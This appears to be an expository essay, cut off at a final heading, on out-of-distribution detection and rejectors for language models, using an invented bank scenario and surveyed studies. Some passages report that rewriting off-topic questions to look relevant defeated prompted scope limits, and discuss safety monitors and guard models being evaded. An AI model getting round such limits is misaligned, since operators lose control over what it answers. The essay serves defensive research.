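Pre-training supplies most of a language model's training text, but later stages do much to shape how the model responds to requests. If pre-training uses 10 trillion tokens and the later stages use 10 billion, a random sample of the whole is 99.9% pre-training text. A detector fitted to that sample would accept half a web page about gardening, because such text is typical of pre-training. It might flag a record of a software agent's calls to a payment system, even if the developer had trained the model heavily on such records in the later stages.

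Pooling data from the training stages so that each is well represented creates a different problem, because a request can resemble the data from one stage but not another. Anthropic lists Breton among the languages in its training sources. If someone asks in Breton for help committing fraud, the language is familiar from pre-training, but the examples that taught the model to refuse such requests may not have included any in Breton. A detector that accepts any request resembling the data from at least one stage would accept this one.

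Some later training stages have no fixed dataset. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for domains such as mathematics and coding. Each expert learns from selected examples, then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it generates answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. The developers then train a single model to match the experts on text that it generates itself. The mathematics examples influence this final model only through the mathematics expert, so it is not obvious whether they belong in the final model's reference set. GPT-6 Astra raises the same question. OpenAI generated some of the synthetic text in its training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the data those models learned from may have influenced GPT-6 Astra indirectly.

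Documents retrieved at run time complicate the choice further. The model's training data doesn't mention an account the bank launched last week, but a system that retrieves the account's terms and adds them to the prompt may answer a question about it correctly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) describes a retrieval store of 1.4 trillion tokens and reports that larger and more varied stores leave fewer inputs outside what the system covers. On that view, the store is part of the reference distribution, which changes each time the bank adds or removes a document. Retrieval can also return irrelevant documents that make the answer worse, so a question that matches something in the store is not necessarily safe to answer.

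### When almost everything is familiar

For the bank's classifier, the list of labels determines whether a shift is semantic or covariate. A general-purpose model has no such list because its answers can use any words, so the distinction loses much of its meaning.

Whether a request counts as new then depends on how finely the detector describes it. If the description is only "a question about medicines" or "a complaint about a bank", hardly any request is new to a model trained on a large part of the web. Nor are most of the inputs treated as unfamiliar in the tests described earlier, such as film reviews and questions about astronauts.

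Almost every fairly long request is new in its exact wording. If a writer has only two reasonable choices for each token, a 50-token request can take 2⁵⁰ forms, or about 1.1 quadrillion. That is more than 70 times the number of tokens in Kimi K2's pre-training data, so most of those forms can't have appeared there, even if the request is ordinary. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, enough for a customer to paste in years of correspondence. Even if each letter is ordinary, nobody has put the same letters together before.

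A useful detector would have to work at a level of detail between these extremes, where the requests it treats as new are the ones the model is likely to get wrong. The training text does not show where that level is. Finding it requires information about the model's errors, which a model-agnostic rejector does not use.

Long prompts also make the vectors harder to use. If a detector averages over 900,000 tokens, an unusual 20-token instruction makes up about 0.002% of the average and hardly changes it. The developer could split the prompt into pieces and score each one, but among thousands of pieces, a few will probably look strange by chance.

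The corrections described earlier, relative Mahalanobis distance and the likelihood ratio, do not help much either, because both need a background broader than the reference set. Such a background is hard to find when the reference set is already most of the public web.

Yang, Han and colleagues disagree with the sceptics, writing that even very large models are "fundamentally bounded by their training data" and that rare cases, changes of domain and deliberate attacks still lead to confident mistakes. They conclude that detection "remains crucial", especially in medicine and self-driving cars. They are surely right about the limits, since a company's private part numbers or a language with almost no written text can be new to any model. But the detectors for language models that they cite do not use the model's whole training set as the reference. Among these, Liu and colleagues' distance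 measures and the likelihood ratio both depend on examples of a particular task. These results support detection where somebody has already chosen a narrow reference set, but they don't show how to do it for an assistant that takes any question.

### How much error a perfect detector could remove

The cost of breadth is easiest to see with a detector that makes no mistakes. Take two invented systems that each receive 1,000 requests.

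Suppose a broad model receives 1,000 requests, all from the same distribution as its training data. It gets 5% of 900 requests wrong and 60% of the other 100, which might be long calculations and questions about obscure people. That is 45 errors plus 60, for an overall error rate of 10.5%. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would flag none of these requests, so coverage would stay at 100% and the error rate at 10.5%. A rejector that could recognize the 100 difficult requests would cut the error rate to 5% at 90% coverage, but it would need some way to measure difficulty.

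The second is a narrow model, such as the bank's classifier. It errs on 2% of familiar requests. Unfamiliar requests make up 10% of its traffic, and it errs on 60% of them. In 1,000 requests, it makes 18 errors on the 900 familiar ones and 60 on the 100 unfamiliar ones, for an overall error rate of 7.8%. A perfect detector withholds the answers to all 100 unfamiliar requests, which lowers the error rate to 2% at 90% coverage. The bank also loses 40 correct answers, which may be acceptable if a clerk can help those customers.

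Both results follow from one formula. Let u be the share of traffic that is unfamiliar, e_u the error rate on it and e_f the error rate on familiar requests. The total error is (1 − u)e_f + u·e_u, and a perfect detector reduces it to e_f. The reduction is therefore

u × (e_u − e_f).

The reduction for the narrow model is 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.02), or 5.8 percentage points. It is zero for the broad model because u is zero.

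A broad model will still receive some unfamiliar requests. Suppose 10 of the difficult 100 are unlike anything in training and the model gets 6 of them wrong. If a perfect detector makes the model abstain on those 10, it leaves 99 errors in 990 answers. The error rate falls only from 10.5% to 10%, because most of the errors were on familiar requests.

The comparison depends on these invented numbers. If unfamiliar requests made up 10% of the broad model's traffic too, and it failed on most of them, detection would be much more useful. A detector could also score how rare a request is instead of classifying it as in or out. If the broad model makes more mistakes on requests that are rare in its training data, this would catch some of them, but it would miss mistakes on hard questions of a common kind.

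### Open corpora and tools for searching them

The most direct reply to the sceptics is to use a model whose developer publishes the training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and other developers have followed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them used for each token, whose weights, training code and data mixtures are public. The model averages 76.7 on a set of standard tests for base models, better than OLMo-3-7B and close to some models of similar active size whose developers publish only the weights. So an open model can perform well, at least among small models. The bank may still want a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, for which it has only the summary.

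Software can search these corpora directly. Infini-gram indexes trillions of tokens and can count how often a phrase of any length occurs in them. OLMoTrace uses this kind of index to find passages in an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and it shows the user the documents they came from. A rejector built this way would not be model-agnostic, because OLMoTrace currently works on the answer, but the bank could run the same search on the customer's question.

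With an open corpus, the bank could draw a real sample, calibrate a threshold on it and check whether a supposedly new test question was in the training data. This almost completely solves the access problem, but it doesn't show how close a match has to be. Exact search may find "can I take ibuprofen with" many times but fail to match the whole question because the customer misspelled the second medicine. A meaningless question assembled from common phrases would match well. Searching by meaning requires a vector for every passage. For 15.5 billion passages and vectors of 768 four-byte numbers, that is about 48 terabytes, which a large company could manage, though it is a lot of infrastructure for a filter.

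Finding the question in the corpus also doesn't mean that the corpus contains the right answer, or that the model learned it. The broad model in the invented case would still make 105 errors even if every training document were public. Open corpora are probably more useful for research, because researchers can use them to check whether a model's mistakes fall on the inputs it has seen least.

### Public web text as a stand-in

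If the real data is secret, the bank could use public web text in its place. This is a reasonable guess about the largest part of the mixture, since both OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl. But the substitute can include text the model wasn't trained on and omit text it was. Developers filter web pages for quality and remove some material altogether, so public web text contains spam and other text that may not have been in the training data. A detector would classify that text as familiar.

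The bank also lacks the training data that developers do not share. Both companies train on some of their users' conversations, subject to privacy settings or the user's permission. A customer's message to the bank's assistant probably resembles those conversations more than it resembles a web page. A detector fitted to web pages could flag the message for its chatty style alone, even though the model was trained on plenty of text in that style. The bank could add public collections of chats to correct this, but it would have to guess how many to add and could not check the guess against the real training mixture.

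Web text works better as a background for a narrow reference set, as in the relative Mahalanobis distance, than as the reference set itself. A background only has to represent ordinary language in general, whereas a reference set has to represent the training data of one particular model, which is a much stronger requirement.

### Inferring what was in the training set

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. In the simplest version, the tester computes the text's perplexity under the model and treats a low value as a sign of membership, because training on a text tends to lower its perplexity. Ordinary phrases have low perplexity even in texts the model wasn't trained on, so better versions compare the text's perplexity under two models or use only the least probable tokens.

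*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on the pre-training data of models whose training data is public, and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings. One reason is that developers train on a huge amount of text and go through it only about once, so any single document has little effect on the model. Another is that non-members can closely resemble members. For example, a news report that was not in the corpus may share most of its sentences with one that was.

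Duan and colleagues also explain why some tests had looked more promising. If the members are articles from before a certain date and the non-members are articles from after it, a method can separate the two by detecting changes in subject and vocabulary. Detecting this shift over time may be useful, but it doesn't establish that the model trained on any particular article.

Even perfect membership inference would not help the bank much, because it would classify almost every message as new. The message "I need to stop the cheque I gave my landlord on Tuesday" was almost certainly not in the training data, and the same is true of nearly all the bank's other messages. Membership inference is better suited to checking whether a benchmark has leaked into the training data.

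### Events after the training cut-off

For the sceptics' opponents, the best example of a shift that outsiders can identify is the passage of time. A model can't have trained on reports of an event that happened after its training data was collected, whatever else its corpus contains. To identify this shift, the bank needs only the model's training cutoff date, which developers often publish.

A model's stated knowledge cut-off is only approximate. OpenAI's developer page gives GPT-6 Astra a cut-off of 30 April 2026, but the company's training summary says that it crawled web pages until about May and gives 6 August as the latest collection date for some of the data. Anthropic says that the datasets for Claude Opus 5 have varying cut-off dates, with some data from as late as July 2026. A model may also contain much less information about the last months or years before its cut-off than about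 earlier ones. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that LLaMA 2 tended to use information from around 2019 despite a cut-off in 2022. An event from 2021 could therefore be poorly covered even though it happened before the cut-off.

A more serious problem is that the correct answer can change while the question stays the same. Yang, Han and colleagues give the example of asking a model trained before 2023 which team Lionel Messi plays for. The model may answer Paris Saint-Germain, although Messi has since moved to Inter Miami. People were asking the same question in the same words years earlier, so a detector that looks only at the input has no basis for flagging it. Yang, Han and colleagues call a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers "concept shift". A detector has a better chance with a question about a company founded last month,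 because the name itself may be new.

The bank can at least test a detector on recent news. Articles about events after 6 August 2026 report facts that were not in GPT-6 Astra's training data, if OpenAI's date is right and covers the version in use. The bank could measure how many of these articles the detector flags. It should compare them with older articles from the same newspapers on the same subjects, because the detector might otherwise be responding to a difference in style. A good result would apply to questions that mention new people and events, but the bank would still have to deal with old questions that have new answers. It could send every question about its own interest rates and fees to a system that looks up the current figure.

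## The case for rejectors on models fine-tuned for one task

Most of the difficulties with a general-purpose assistant don't arise with the bank's message classifier. The bank has all of the messages used for fine-tuning, and they are all about banking. "Unlike the training data" therefore means unlike those messages, whatever else the pre-training data contained. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* argues for this reading. Developers now usually adapt a pre-trained model instead of training one from scratch, so the familiar data is whatever they adapted it to. For a model fine-tuned on legal documents, the question is whether a new document is a legal one.

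Even some researchers who doubt that detection can work for general-purpose models accept it for models fine-tuned for one task. Hofmann and colleagues name undisclosed training data and multi-stage training as obstacles for large language models, but they ran their main tests on a summarizer and a translator, each with a known dataset for its task.

### LLaMA before and after fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues ran an early large-scale test on four LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. For far shift, the familiar texts were film-review sentences or newsgroup posts, and the unfamiliar ones came from datasets for other tasks, such as translation. For near shift, they took the banking requests from Larson and colleagues' dataset and treated half of the request types as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, then did the same with the travel requests.

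Without any fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on far shift at every model size. On near shift between banking requests, the AUROC was 0.896 for the smallest model and 0.951 for the largest. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar requests, the smallest model let through 57% of unfamiliar requests and the largest let through 26%. The AUROC did not improve steadily with size, as the 30-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.895, no better than the smallest.

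Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its AUROC on banking to 0.958 and cut the share of unfamiliar requests it accepted to 23%. The share fell from 68% to 4.5% on travel requests. The fine-tuned small model did better than the largest model without fine-tuning, though only slightly on banking.

Before fine-tuning, the vectors of familiar and unfamiliar banking requests are mixed together, because the model represents them all as banking. To label requests correctly, the model has to distinguish a transfer from a blocked account, so training gathers each request type into a tighter cluster and moves the clusters apart. Tighter clusters increase the Mahalanobis distance to a new request type because its formula divides by the variance. Suppose the new type lies 3 units from the nearest cluster's mean, in a direction where familiar messages have a variance of 4. Its squared Mahalanobis distance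 is 9/4 = 2.25. If fine-tuning reduces the variance to 0.25 and leaves the new type where it was, the squared distance becomes 9/0.25 = 36.

However, fine-tuning can pull a new type of input into a known type's cluster if the two differ only in ways that didn't matter for predicting the training labels. LLaMA still sometimes classified "what is the balance on my bills" as a question about a bank balance. RoBERTa, which Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned, made this mistake with most questions about bills, and its AUROC on banking was only 0.821.

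They also found that with only ten examples of each banking request type, cosine distance reached 0.968 on the fine-tuned model, about the same as with the full dataset. But storing the untuned model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory, lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC on one far-shift test from 0.991 to 0.955, so an operator who compresses a model should test its detector again.

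### When task training damages detection

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that fine-tuning can also make detection worse. They used RoBERTa, with newsgroup posts as the familiar texts. The pre-trained model separated these perfectly from the sentence pairs of a reasoning dataset, with an AUROC of 1.000. After ten passes of ordinary classification training, the AUROC fell to 0.945, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the posts also accepted 28.5% of the sentence pairs. Training helped on near shift between categories of news, as it did for LLaMA, raising the AUROC from 0.550, hardly better than guessing, to 0.877.

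The pre-trained model puts all the newsgroup posts in one compact cluster and the reasoning texts in another. Classification training splits the newsgroup cluster by topic. After a single pass, the average angle between the centres of two topics grew from 1.5 degrees to 91. The classifier has no topic for a foreign text, so the text ends up between the topics it most resembles, where a distance score distinguishes it less reliably from a familiar post. News stories in a new category, however, start out mixed with the familiar ones, so splitting the cluster helps to separate them.

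The damage grows with training. In one variant the AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass to 0.919 after ten, and Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise. Another option is to freeze the pre-trained model and train only a classifier on top of it, which leaves the vectors unchanged. But that classifier was too inaccurate, classifying 61% of familiar posts correctly against 86% for full fine-tuning.

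*Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compares four tests in which the texts came from a new source but the labels still applied with four in which new classes appeared. Fine-tuning RoBERTa lowered the average Mahalanobis AUROC on new sources from 0.933 to 0.723 and raised it on new classes from 0.742 to 0.885. In one new-source test, the familiar film reviews averaged 19 tokens and the unfamiliar ones 230, so length alone would nearly separate them. Length doesn't determine whether a review is positive, and training gradually removed information about length and word order from the model's vectors. Detection of the long reviews declined at the same time.

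Whether this counts as damage depends on what the operator wants. If a customer asks in heavy slang to pay a bill, the bank's model may well choose the right label, and a detector that has become less sensitive to style will accept the message. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still answer such inputs, but they recommend rejecting them in safety-critical settings because accuracy tends to fall significantly. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of shift can keep a copy of the model from before fine-tuning and combine the scores from both versions. Across the eight tests, the share of unfamiliar texts that Chen and colleagues' combined detector accepted was about 8 percentage points lower than with the best earlier method.

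Liu and colleagues propose a different remedy: training the model to write the label as text instead of attaching a classifier to it. When they compared the two methods on film reviews using the same LLaMA model, every detector did better with the written labels. On newsgroup posts, the AUROC was 0.997 before this generative fine-tuning and 0.995 after it. Texts still form a cluster for each class, but texts from other tasks stay clearly apart from these clusters.

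This seems to solve the problem for far shift. It is less clear whether it does for changes of style or source, because Liu and colleagues left out the long film reviews when the short ones were the familiar data, a shift on which Chen and colleagues found heavy losses. Long training can also still cause overfitting, especially for scores based on label probabilities.

### Likelihood ratios and question answering

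The likelihood ratio suits fine-tuned models particularly well because the operator probably already has both the base model and the fine-tuned one. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had an AUROC of 1.000 on three far shifts from newsgroup posts. On near shift, it scored 0.993 and 0.994 on two small sets of commands to digital assistants, but only 0.917 on Larson and colleagues' full dataset, where a 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.915.

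A Mahalanobis method that used the request labels reached 0.982 on the same data. The ratio ignores labels, and Larson and colleagues' dataset has 150 of them, compared with 13 or fewer in the sets of commands. This fits the general argument about breadth, because requests from ten unrelated domains make a fairly broad reference set, but labels let a detector treat it as 150 narrow ones.

The results were much less encouraging for models that answer questions. The paper tested Llama 2 models that other developers had fine-tuned for mathematics and for law, with general questions as the unfamiliar inputs. When the detector scored only the question, its AUROCs for the mathematics model were 0.21 and 0.13 on two sets of reading-comprehension questions and 0.97 on a set about everyday physical tasks. Reversing the score wouldn't fix the low values, because the detector would then fail on the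 physical tasks. The law model had the same problem.

The paper attributes this to questions being short and uninformative, and it suggests scoring the answer instead, since a specialized model tends to give strange answers to questions outside its specialty. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated that 60% of the states have them and answered 30. Scoring the answer alone produced AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.92 for the mathematics model and 0.89 to 0.99 for the law model. Scoring the answer given the question worked better for mathematics, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.99, but the AUROC fell as low as 0.005 for law.

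An operator would therefore need examples of unfamiliar questions to know which version to use. A rejector that scores the answer is also no longer model-agnostic. The case for rejectors on fine-tuned models is much stronger when the model sorts requests than when it answers questions.

### Tests on medical models

Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond fine-tuning*, took their vectors from the part of the model that fine-tuning adds. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns small extra matrices. If a layer originally computes W₀x, the adapted layer computes

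W₀x + BAx,

where B and A are the new matrices. Developers usually merge them into W₀ after training to make the model faster. Salimbeni and colleagues kept them separate and joined the values of Ax from all layers into one vector. Since A learns only from the fine-tuning data, these values presumably reflect what mattered for the new task.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was fine-tuned on MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The near-shift inputs came from a different collection of exam questions. With ordinary last-layer vectors, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.428 on clinical knowledge and 0.312 on anatomy. Using LoRA vectors raised these scores to 0.814 and 0.733. Questions on law and computer science were easy to detect with either type of vector. The relative Mahalanobis distance, with other medical questions as the background,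 achieved some of this gain using the ordinary vectors, reaching 0.688 on clinical knowledge and 0.730 on anatomy.

A hospital that fine-tuned a model to answer medical questions would probably want it to answer these near-shift questions rather than reject them. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists anatomy among MedMCQA's 21 subjects, so a detector that flags anatomy questions from another exam must be responding to something other than the subject, such as the questions' style or difficulty.

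Salimbeni and colleagues also found that the distance barely predicted wrong answers. With LoRA vectors, its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.53 on MedMCQA, 0.52 on near shift and 0.51 on far shift. Adding the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how undecided the model is among the options, raised these only to 0.59, 0.58 and 0.54.

Gupta and colleagues tested two specialized models, EYE-LLaMA for eye care and MentaLLaMA for mental health. Their detector assumes that a model has more redundancy for familiar questions, so its answer should withstand the loss of more neurons. They switch off the most active neurons in a layer, five at a time up to 30, until another language model judges that the answer's meaning has changed. The fewer neurons this takes, the less familiar they consider the question.

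They do this in three layers, turn each result into a conformal p-value, and double the average of the three. The doubling keeps false alarms within the limit even when the layers' results are related, but it also makes the detector less likely to reject a question. If the p-values are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, their average is 0.05 and the combined value is 0.10, so a system with a 5% limit accepts the question.

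The unfamiliar inputs were questions about Covid-19 research and MedMCQA questions, with the eye-care ones removed for EYE-LLaMA. The AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA, and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA. EYE-LLaMA's false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit at every setting. MentaLLaMA's exceeded some of the higher limits, which the paper attributes to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well enough.

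The detector was compared only with variants of the paper's own method, so these numbers do not show whether it beats a Mahalanobis distance or a likelihood ratio. It may also be partly detecting the multiple-choice format, since all of MedMCQA is multiple choice and Gupta and colleagues found that answers to such questions change more easily.

One result for the first of the three layers in EYE-LLaMA is also hard to explain. On the Covid-19 questions, the raw score had an AUROC of 0.53, but the p-value computed from it had an AUROC of 0.77. Converting the score to a p-value keeps the inputs in the same order, so it should not change the AUROC by itself. The two versions may have differed in how they treated questions whose answers never changed.

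The paper calls its method model-agnostic because it can be applied to any specialized model. But the method alters the model's neurons and compares the model's answers, so in the terms used here it is a dependent rejector. It is also slow, since one question can require 15 or more extra answers. That might be acceptable for a medical service with few users, but probably not for a bank's message queue.

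### Sources, breadth and newer models

Hofmann and colleagues' summarization results look even better when broken down by source. Their summarizer was trained on BBC articles. With a threshold that accepted 95% of those, their detector accepted almost no Reddit posts or chat dialogues and 13% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, compared with 74% for the next best method. Their detector for the translation model accepted 22% of texts about information technology but 95% of sentences from a 2014 news test set, so it did not distinguish the news sentences from in-distribution text. Accepting them may be right, however, because researchers routinely use that test set to evaluate translation models.

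Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tried to keep Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters within a domain without fine-tuning them. An auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder represents each layer's vector as a few active features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. The detector keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and learns from familiar examples which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next. It then flags inputs that produce unusual sequences of features.

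An early version of the detector that analyzed layers separately averaged an AUROC of 0.845 over 12 pairs of datasets, and one that analyzed successive layers averaged 0.916. The finished method was competitive with the likelihood ratio on three near-shift datasets. But the smaller model did far worse on Larson and colleagues' 150 request types. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that so many unrelated requests activate overlapping features, so there is no clear pattern for a new request to differ from.

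Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and most of the other models in these tests are older. Newer models may represent requests more distinctly, as the largest LLaMA model did, but there is little evidence for this.

### When a rejector is worth having

In the previous section's invented example, 100 of the bank's 1,000 requests were unfamiliar, its classifier made 78 errors, and a perfect detector cut the error rate from 7.8% to 2%. If the bank instead used the detector from Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, which flags 77% of unfamiliar banking requests and 5% of familiar ones, it would withhold answers to 77 unfamiliar and 45 familiar requests. If the requests the detector misses are no easier or harder than the others, about 31 errors would remain among 878 answers, an error rate of 3.5%. Without fine-tuning, the same model's detector would flag only 43% of unfamiliar requests,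 and the error rate would be 5.6%.

To get the lower error rate, the bank needs a clerk to read 122 messages. If an error costs five times as much as having a clerk read a message, the total cost falls from 390 units to about 277. If an error costs only twice as much, the total rises from 156 to about 184, and the bank would do better to answer everything. The bank breaks even when an error costs about 2.6 times as much. Rejection therefore makes sense only if there is a fallback and errors are costly compared with using it. The bank's fallback is a clerk, but it could be another model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* suggests using the likelihood ratio to choose between a specialized model and a general one.

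The other conditions concern the reference set. The model should have one task, because detection weakened on the broad set of 150 request types unless the detector used the labels. The operator needs the reference data, which a bank that buys a fine-tuned model from a supplier may not get. The inputs must also be stable, because when the bank launches a new kind of account, the detector will flag questions about it until someone adds examples and recalibrates the threshold.

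A queue for sorting customers' messages can meet all five conditions. A service that assigns codes to medical records or sorts legal filings by type might also meet them, provided that a person handles the cases on which it abstains. A writing assistant for the bank's staff would fail the first condition and probably the stability condition.

### Approved use and the model's ability

One objection is that a fine-tuned model keeps many of its earlier abilities. If the bank fine-tunes a model to write replies instead of choosing labels, the model may still know which medicines are dangerous together. It could then answer the medicine question correctly, even though the question is unlike every message in the fine-tuning set. A detector prevents fewer errors the more the model can still do outside its task. Salimbeni and colleagues' near-random results on wrong answers support this objection,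 at least for multiple-choice questions.

Fine-tuning sometimes damages those abilities. The mathematics model treated a yes-or-no question about power plants as an arithmetic problem, and Gupta and colleagues report that MentaLLaMA connected most unrelated questions to mental health. The objection therefore applies to some fine-tuned models more than others, and an operator would have to test their own model to see how far it applies.

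Supporters' better reply is that the bank may not want its system to give medical advice even if the advice is right. The bank has no licence to give such advice, has not checked it and could be liable for it. A model may be able to handle requests outside its approved use, and it may also fail at requests within it. For example, a customer might ask the bank to work out the interest on an overdraft that changed every day for a month, which is a banking question, but the model may get the sum wrong.

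Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measure "operational safety", which they define as accepting requests within a system's purpose and refusing the rest. By this standard, a correct answer to the medical question is a failure. They argue that answering a forbidden question, even a harmless one, is a loss of control that could lead to legal trouble, and they cite a case against Air Canada. That case illustrates the other problem, because the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about the airline's own bereavement fares, a subject it was supposed to handle. A filter for unfamiliar topics would probably have let the question through.

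An AUROC for separating banking requests from other requests is direct evidence of how well a detector can keep the model to its approved use, if the familiar examples match what the bank approves. It is at most indirect evidence about whether the model's answers are correct.

A request can resemble the fine-tuning examples and still be forbidden. Lei and colleagues' test systems have rules against processing transactions and revealing sensitive data. A customer who asks the bank's assistant to move money uses the same vocabulary as one who asks how to do it, and the fine-tuning set may contain hundreds of these permitted how-to questions. A detector would then treat the forbidden request as familiar.

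### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

The other objection is that companies may no longer need fine-tuned models for such jobs. The bank could describe the task to a capable general model and tell it to refuse everything else. The bank would need no training examples, and when it launched a new account, it could add a sentence to the description.

*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a system of this kind for scientists who submit protein structures to a public database. Before the system searches its documents, a language model checks whether the incoming message is on topic. Its instructions allow questions about subjects such as submissions, data formats and validation reports, and exclude sales pitches, job applications and spam. Users can contact the support team if the documents don't cover their question. The help desk has a narrow purpose and a fallback, but it does not use a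 fine-tuned rejector.

Examples can also go into the prompt. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), a paper on systems that answer from a collection of documents, includes a prompt with ten questions within a chatbot's scope and ten outside it. GPT-4o uses these examples to decide whether a new question is in scope. This needs far less data than fine-tuning, but someone still has to choose the examples.

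Some customer service systems still use fine-tuned models. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a classifier in a commercial system that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. When the classifier is uncertain about a message, a fine-tuned language model decides whether the message is out of scope. This rejector uses the classifier's uncertainty, so it is not model-agnostic, but it operates in the kind of setting that supporters have in mind. None of these works reports how many companies fine-tune models and how many rely on prompts.

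Prompting has also been unreliable. Lei and colleagues used written instructions to turn each general model into 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked them exam questions from unrelated subjects. In English, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters accepted 99.6% of on-topic questions but refused only 70% of off-topic ones, while Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters refused 99% of the off-topic ones. When another model rewrote the questions to look relevant to the assistant's job, the refusal rates fell to 4% for Llama 3.3 and 29% for Qwen3. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 76% of the disguised questions, but it also refused 27% of legitimate ones. Reminding the models of their instructions helped considerably, raising Llama 3.3's refusal rate by up to 41 percentage points.

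These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may follow such instructions much better. The comparison with detectors is also incomplete, because Lei and colleagues did not test a distance method. Distance methods detect far shift almost perfectly in other tests, and plain exam questions are a far shift for most of the assistants. But a distance method might miss the disguised questions too, since they use the vocabulary of familiar requests.

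The bank could combine the two approaches by replacing its classifier with a prompted general model and keeping the old messages as the reference set for a filter in front of it. Shaheen and Mendelson's detector and a distance computed with a separate encoder both need familiar examples but no fine-tuning. The bank would lose the improvement on near shift that fine-tuning brought in Liu and colleagues' tests, so questions about mortgages would be more likely to get past the filter than questions about medicines.

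## The case for modelling accepted use instead of pre-training data

The bank's website assistant runs on a general-purpose model whose developer has not released its training data. The bank could still build an out-of-distribution detector, because the reference distribution does not have to be the model's training data. It could collect a few thousand requests that its staff consider acceptable and flag new requests that depart from them.

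Ganguly and colleagues use ordinary safe requests as the reference. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, use the training data of a safety monitor that distinguishes safe from unsafe conversations. Whoever builds either detector already has the reference data, so they don't need the undisclosed pre-training corpus.

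The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to flag unsafe conversations. Ganguly and colleagues argue that guard models favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one kind of request that the examples left out, while the defender has to keep adding examples. Modelling safe use requires no list of harms, but it works only if safe requests occupy a fairly compact region and harmful ones fall outside it. Ganguly and colleagues write that attacks are out-of-distribution "by definition" because they must deviate from natural language. This is plausible for attacks that rely on strange wording, but much less so for plain-English requests for help with fraud.

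### How the detector measures typicality

T3, the detector that Ganguly and colleagues built, takes its 40,000 or so safe prompts from public datasets such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. It scales the vectors from its three encoders to length 1. For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. It also draws a ball around every new text, large enough to reach the k-th nearest of the other new texts. Four statistics then describe how each new text relates to the reference set:

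- Precision is 1 if the new text lies inside any reference text's ball, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of reference balls that contain the new text, divided by k times the number of reference texts.
- Recall is the share of reference texts that lie inside the new text's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if the new text's ball contains at least one reference text, and 0 otherwise.

(This "recall" is unrelated to the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches.)

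If k is 1 and each text is a point on a line, reference texts at 0, 1 and 3 have balls with radii of 1, 1 and 2. The new texts are at 1.5, 10 and 11. The text at 1.5 lies inside the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. Its own ball has a radius of 8.5, the distance to the text at 10, and contains all three reference texts, so its recall and coverage are both 1. The text at 10 lies in no reference ball, and its own ball has a radius of 1, the distance to the text at 11, and contains no reference text, so all four of its statistics are 0.

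T3 computes four statistics with each of three encoders, giving 12 numbers per text. To learn which values are normal, it splits the reference set in half and compares one half with the other. It then fits either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine to the results. New texts with unlikely combinations of values get high scores. T3 trains without harmful examples, and the reference set can be quite small. With 1,000 safe prompts, the AUROC was already about 0.9.

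A text's recall and coverage depend on which other texts arrive with it. Without the text at 11, the ball around the text at 10 would have stretched 8.5 units and contained the reference text at 3, raising the recall of the text at 10 to 1/3 and its coverage to 1.

Without these two statistics, the reported false alarm rates on four test sets were between 21% and 35%, compared with at most 1.6% for the full system. A benchmark batch may contain thousands of hateful posts, which lie close together and therefore have small balls. A live service might receive one such post among hundreds of ordinary messages, and its ball would be much larger. T3 may therefore work less well in service than in these tests, unless the operator finds a good substitute for the batch.

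### Harm or style

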